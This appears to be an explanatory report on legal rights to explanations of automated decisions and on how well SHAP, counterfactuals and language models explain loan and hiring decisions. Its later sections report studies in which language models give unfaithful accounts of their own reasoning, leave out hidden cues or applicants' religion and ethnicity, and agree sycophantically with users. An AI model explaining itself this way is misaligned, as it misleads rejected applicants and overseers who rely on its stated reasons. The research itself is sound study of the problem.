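Outside credit, Americans have far weaker rights to be told the reasons for a decision, and some states have tried to extend them. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and other important matters. It would have required organisations to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, say how the AI had contributed and where the data came from, and offer a chance to correct the data and appeal. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and passed another on automated decisions in 2026, with rulemaking to follow. What companies in Colorado must now tell the people they turn down may therefore differ from the 2024 requirements.

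Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more automated decisions. The Act's safeguards require them to give people information about significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement, and to let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The judgment in CK's case came after Britain had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but do not have to follow it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report in September 2026, but its recommendations do not change the law unless the government or Parliament acts on them.

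### Can the common methods meet these duties?

None of these laws requires an organisation to use a particular explanation method. If the applicant with savings and a low income in the two-feature loan example asked her lender for an explanation under the GDPR, the lender could reply using any of the four common methods.

LIME's numbers, 0.46 for a high income and 0.14 for savings, are hard to present as the procedure "actually applied", since the lender did not use the fitted line to decide. SHAP's values, −0.225 and +0.075, come from the lender's model, but a judge could reasonably doubt that they are easy to understand, especially without the reference group. An anchor would be clear but would not show the applicant what a higher income would have changed.

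The counterfactual, "with a high income we would have approved you", is the closest to what the CJEU suggested. But it mentions only income, and the judgment also requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A better reply would combine several kinds of information:

> We used two facts about you: your income, which we have recorded as low, and your savings. You scored 0.3 and needed 0.5. With a high income you would have scored 0.8. Without savings you would have scored 0.2, and we would still have refused you.

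She can check both facts and see how each affected the decision. The lender produced the reply by running the model three times and did not need an explanation method. With thirty interacting features, the same approach would take pages, and the lender would have to choose what to leave out. The duty to be concise then conflicts with the duty to describe what the model really did, and the judgment gives no guidance on how to balance them.

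Article 86 requires information that no method of explaining a model can supply. The role of the AI system in the procedure depends on facts about the organisation: whether the recruiter saw the ranking before reading the applications, how often recruiters depart from it and who has the authority to do so. The main elements of the decision may include the recruiter's own reasons, which are not in the model.

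American lenders need to give only a short list of factors, but it must include every factor that was a main reason for the decision. Lenders can use SHAP to rank the factors. However, when Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same decision, the top features often changed, so a lender relying on one run could leave out a main reason. The Bureau had warned in a 2022 circular that post-hoc explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for some models.

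Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions for Europe in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They derived requirements for explanations from several areas of law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company directors to check the advice they rely on. They found that each area calls for explanations with different properties, and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements. The biggest gaps were in the correctness of explanations and how confident anyone can be in them. A lender therefore cannot assume that a chart that satisfies its board will also satisfy a refused customer's legal rights.

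In *The Explanation Dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of a credit decision through a questionnaire and follow-up interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought that important information was missing. They also pointed out that the lender chooses the explanation but has different interests from the person who receives it. A court might be more lenient than these experts, but a lender will find it hard to argue that an explanation is "intelligible" to the public if lawyers who specialise in the subject struggle with it.

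### What a right can achieve without a good explanation

CK's case suggests that these rights can be useful even before researchers invent better explanation methods. She never received a satisfactory explanation during the proceedings described in the judgment, but her request revealed that the agency had described her as a good risk while the phone operator was treating her as a bad one. This discrepancy, which no SHAP chart would have shown, came out because the agency had to answer in writing and a court compared its answer with what had happened.

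The legal scholar Margot Kaminski made a broader version of this argument in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019). She reads the GDPR as giving individuals enough information to use their rights, while letting regulators and auditors look much further into the system. On this view, a short letter does not have to be enough on its own to hold a lender to account. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets works the same way, since the authority or court may see material that the affected person does not.

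A duty to explain can also change what an organisation does before anyone complains. A lender that must state specific reasons has to find out what they are, and may discover that its model relies on something the lender would not want to defend. But its staff may still treat the duty as a form to fill in, as many students did when Nahar and colleagues asked them to follow a transparency policy. Rights that depend on individual requests are also weaker because few people will spend years in court over a €10 phone contract.

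The credit directive's right to human review avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on how good the explanation is. If the lender has recorded an applicant's income wrongly, an employee who reopens the file and asks for a payslip can find the mistake without understanding the model. The review will achieve much less if the employee only looks at the score again.

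## Can a language model explain its own decisions to a non-expert?

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to generate text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and organisations can use these models to sort job applications or assess loans. A rejected applicant who asks such a system for its reasons gets a few ordinary sentences instead of a chart or a list of decimals. The plain wording seems to remove the main barrier for lay readers, though the explanation must also be true.

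There are three ways to use a language model to explain a decision.

| Use | What makes the decision | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | The language model | The same model, when somebody asks it why |
| Visible reasoning | The language model | Text that the model writes before its answer |
| Translation | Another model, such as the five-hundred-tree loan model | A language model that puts SHAP values or a counterfactual into prose |

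If a language model puts another system's SHAP values into prose, anyone who has those values can check the prose against them. Readers have nothing comparable to check against when the model explains its own decision, because that decision comes from a calculation with billions of learned numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model's explanation of how it did even simple arithmetic can be far from how it actually did it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced the internal steps by which one version of Claude adds 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer must end in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

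When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. The mismatch is probably because the model learned to describe addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by getting better at predicting the answers.

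The model's false account of how it adds numbers does little harm. The method taught in school always gives the right sum, so someone who believed the model used it could still predict the model's answers. But a job applicant who believes a false account may not be able to predict the model's next decision. If a model rejected her because of her name but wrote that she lacked experience, she might spend two years gaining experience and be rejected again.

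### Planting a reason

Researchers usually can't find out the true reasons for a model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A. If a model answers A only when the remark is there, the remark changed the answer, and an accurate explanation has to mention it. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

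*CRoS* (2026) describes a recent version of the test. The researchers start with open-ended questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to that wrong answer, which it is unlikely to hit on by chance. A second language model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

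If the hint changed 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledged it in 30 of them, the score would be 15 per cent.

In 2025 Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, by giving them hints. Among the cases where a model used a hint, the share in which its working mentioned the hint was often below 20 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which cites this result, adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other language models.

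Some written reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as with a hard math problem. A model may not need written reasoning to decide on a short loan application, so that evidence may not apply there. The need for written reasoning can also change. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

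### Loans, jobs and university places

A planted hint is artificial, and nobody applying for a loan adds a note that a professor favours approval. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested details that real applications contain. They had seven language models decide on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model suggested details that might matter, such as the applicant's sex or tone of writing, and produced two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that detail. The size of an effect is

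$$\Delta = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{first version}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{second version})$$

The researchers reported a detail as an unmentioned influence if its effect was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while its reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as a weakness outweighed by good credit. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference of about 90 loans.

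| Detail in the loan application | Model | Change in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity instead of majority | Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.0 |
| Proficient English instead of weaker English | Gemma 3 27B | +4.8 |
| Formal tone instead of informal | Gemma 3 27B | +4.4 |
| Woman instead of man | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.8 |

The effects of sex that the explanations left out all favoured women, and those of race or ethnicity all favoured minorities. Applicants who lost out would have read a sensible explanation about their debts. The effect of tone matters for people without much schooling, who could have quickly reworded their applications if the explanation had mentioned it.

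The effects are small, and some pairs may have differed in more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the candidate details for this reason, but it was not perfect. All seven models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

The test also counts a detail as mentioned even if the reasoning dismisses it, which favours the models. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. On loans, Grok described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and an applicant reading this could not tell whether it was true.

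### Do the stated reasons help anyone predict the model?

An explanation can leave something out and still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that tests with planted hints are designed to find only failures, and that these particular failures will disappear as models improve, whether or not the explanations get better. They instead measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions.

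In their test, a language model first decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then sees a similar case that differs in one or two features and predicts the model's decision, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

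If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has cut the observer's error rate by 30 per cent (0.09 / 0.30). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations cut the error rate by between 11 and 37 per cent. These results are more favourable to self-explanations than those of the hint tests, and they address what an applicant would ask, which is what the model would do if her circumstances were different.

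However, depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

All five observers were language models, and a lay reader might learn less from the same explanation or be easier to mislead. The average result also doesn't help an individual reader spot a misleading explanation, since nothing in the explanation marks it as misleading.

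Researchers also disagree about whether a model has information about its own decisions that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such an advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a question would affect the answers, and each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after the same training. The two studies set different tasks, so both results may be right. If the second result holds more widely, a rejected applicant could get an equally good explanation from a model run by an independent adviser, who has no stake in defending the decision.

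### Putting SHAP values into prose

A language model that only translates has an easier task, and it seems to do the basic part well. *NEURON* (2026) describes a medical system whose written summaries covered, on average, 94 per cent of the total weight of the SHAP values. In the two-feature loan example, with −0.225 for income and +0.075 for savings, a letter that mentioned only income would cover 75 per cent. But coverage measures only whether the text mentions a feature, so a letter could mention both and still misstate how a higher income would change her score.

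Lay readers prefer prose to charts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of XAIstories, a system that turns SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the original output in 93 per cent of cases for SHAP and 90 per cent for counterfactuals. In an objective test, they also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better with the SHAP narratives than with the raw values. This is the best evidence that translating a model's output into prose helps lay people.

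Other evidence is weaker. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay participants rated a SHAP chart easier to understand when a language model had added text suited to their background, and some valued having it in their own language, but these were self-ratings. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a combination of charts and written summaries was rated the most interpretable, but by clinical experts rather than patients.

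Well-written explanations may not help their readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models describe the SHAP values of a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. An earlier study had rated such texts at 4 or more out of 5 for quality. The readers were also language models, standing in for lay people. They already had the SHAP values, and adding the text did not make them significantly better at judging how wrong a forecast was or at predicting what would happen if the inputs changed. Their average confidence was 3.95 out of 5 with the right text, 3.90 with text about a different week, and 3.81 with no text.

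The last experiment is the most worrying for affected people. The researchers falsified earlier weeks' electricity use, making it too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one, and ran the model again. The SHAP values correctly described forecasts based on false data, and the text put those values into sensible sentences. Readers recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without the text, but only 15 per cent with it.

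A loan applicant whose file lists the wrong income is in much the same position. The explanation "Your modest income was the main factor" would translate the SHAP values faithfully but hide the mistake. Human readers might do better than the language models did, especially with data about themselves, but nobody has run this experiment with applicants.

### Looking inside the model

The addition study is an example of mechanistic interpretability, research into how the parts of a neural network together produce its output. If researchers could explain a loan decision this way, an applicant would not have to rely on the model's own explanation.

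This is now a large field. Of the 617 explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 19 per cent dealt with mechanistic interpretability and 31 per cent with explanations in terms of concepts that the network represents; some covered both. They do not extend their criticism of the field to research that aims only at scientific understanding, but they warn that a method may succeed in showing a model's internal workings without helping anyone decide what to do.

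Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three current tools help explain ordinary behaviour. All three read activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One answers questions about them, one describes them in prose and one breaks them down into recognisable concepts. They then asked a strong language model to predict whether a change to a question would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it read the conversation alone.

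The tools usually detected both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The tool that writes prose produced an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour. An applicant would learn that the model had represented both "career break" and "reject", which she could have guessed. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a quirk. The study did not cover methods that intervene in the network, so it does not show that tracing a decision step by step would also fail.

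At present, only people with access to a model's internal numbers can use these tools. That means the company that developed the model or, if the company has published it, anyone with the necessary skill and computers. An employer that rents a model over the internet normally has no such access, and neither does a rejected applicant.

Rerunning a model on edited inputs requires neither access to its internals nor special skill. In one case studied by Karvonen and colleagues, a model was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error. A full investigation, in which a language model designed and ran 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

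An employer could offer the same to a rejected applicant who suspects her career break counted against her. It would have to run the application many times with the break and many times without, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, language models can give different answers, and different reasons, for identical inputs. If a model accepts an application in 60 per cent of runs, two runs of that application will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single changed result would prove very little. *Beyond Explanation* proposed giving people 50 tests of a model that had decided against them. If each run of a language model counted as a test, 25 runs with the career break and 25 without would use up the whole allowance on one question.

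The employer would also have to keep the exact model and instructions it used, and someone would have to choose edits that make sense for her. Research on the model's internal computations could suggest which details to test. Before this research could replace the reruns, its tools would have to identify the cause of a particular decision, and researchers would have to show that the tools do so correctly in ordinary cases, where nobody has planted the cause.

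### Follow-up questions and persuasive mistakes

The strongest argument for language models is that people can ask them follow-up questions, unlike with a letter. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems, which found that explanations that adapt to the user contributed most to understanding and were used least.

The benefit depends on where the chatbot gets its answers. Suppose the refused applicant with savings and a low income asks whether a higher income would have helped. A chatbot with only her SHAP values would have to guess, while one that can run the lender's model would find that she would have scored 0.8. If she then asked whether she would have needed her savings as well, it could run the model again and find that a high income alone scores 0.5, just enough for approval. The language model interprets her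 questions and phrases the replies, which it does well, while the facts come from the lender's model.

Without such a connection, the chatbot can make another plausible mistake each time it answers a further question. *From Plausible to Actionable* lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, among the reasons to doubt what models write about themselves. If an applicant asks "Was it because of my age?", the chatbot may say yes because she suggested it. She might then base a complaint on a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, or drop a good complaint because the chatbot confidently said no.

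Marusich and colleagues measured how persuasive such explanations are by asking 320 people to judge whether someone earned above a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and most also saw its reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons did not make people's judgements more accurate (p = 0.44), but they did make people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was small, and participants learned after every case whether they had been correct, whereas an applicant reading about her own refusal gets no such feedback.

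She does know her own circumstances, which the participants did not, and this could protect her from some false statements. If the chatbot tells her that she has missed three payments and that these outweighed her long employment, she can check the first claim, but she can't check the second unless someone runs the model again.
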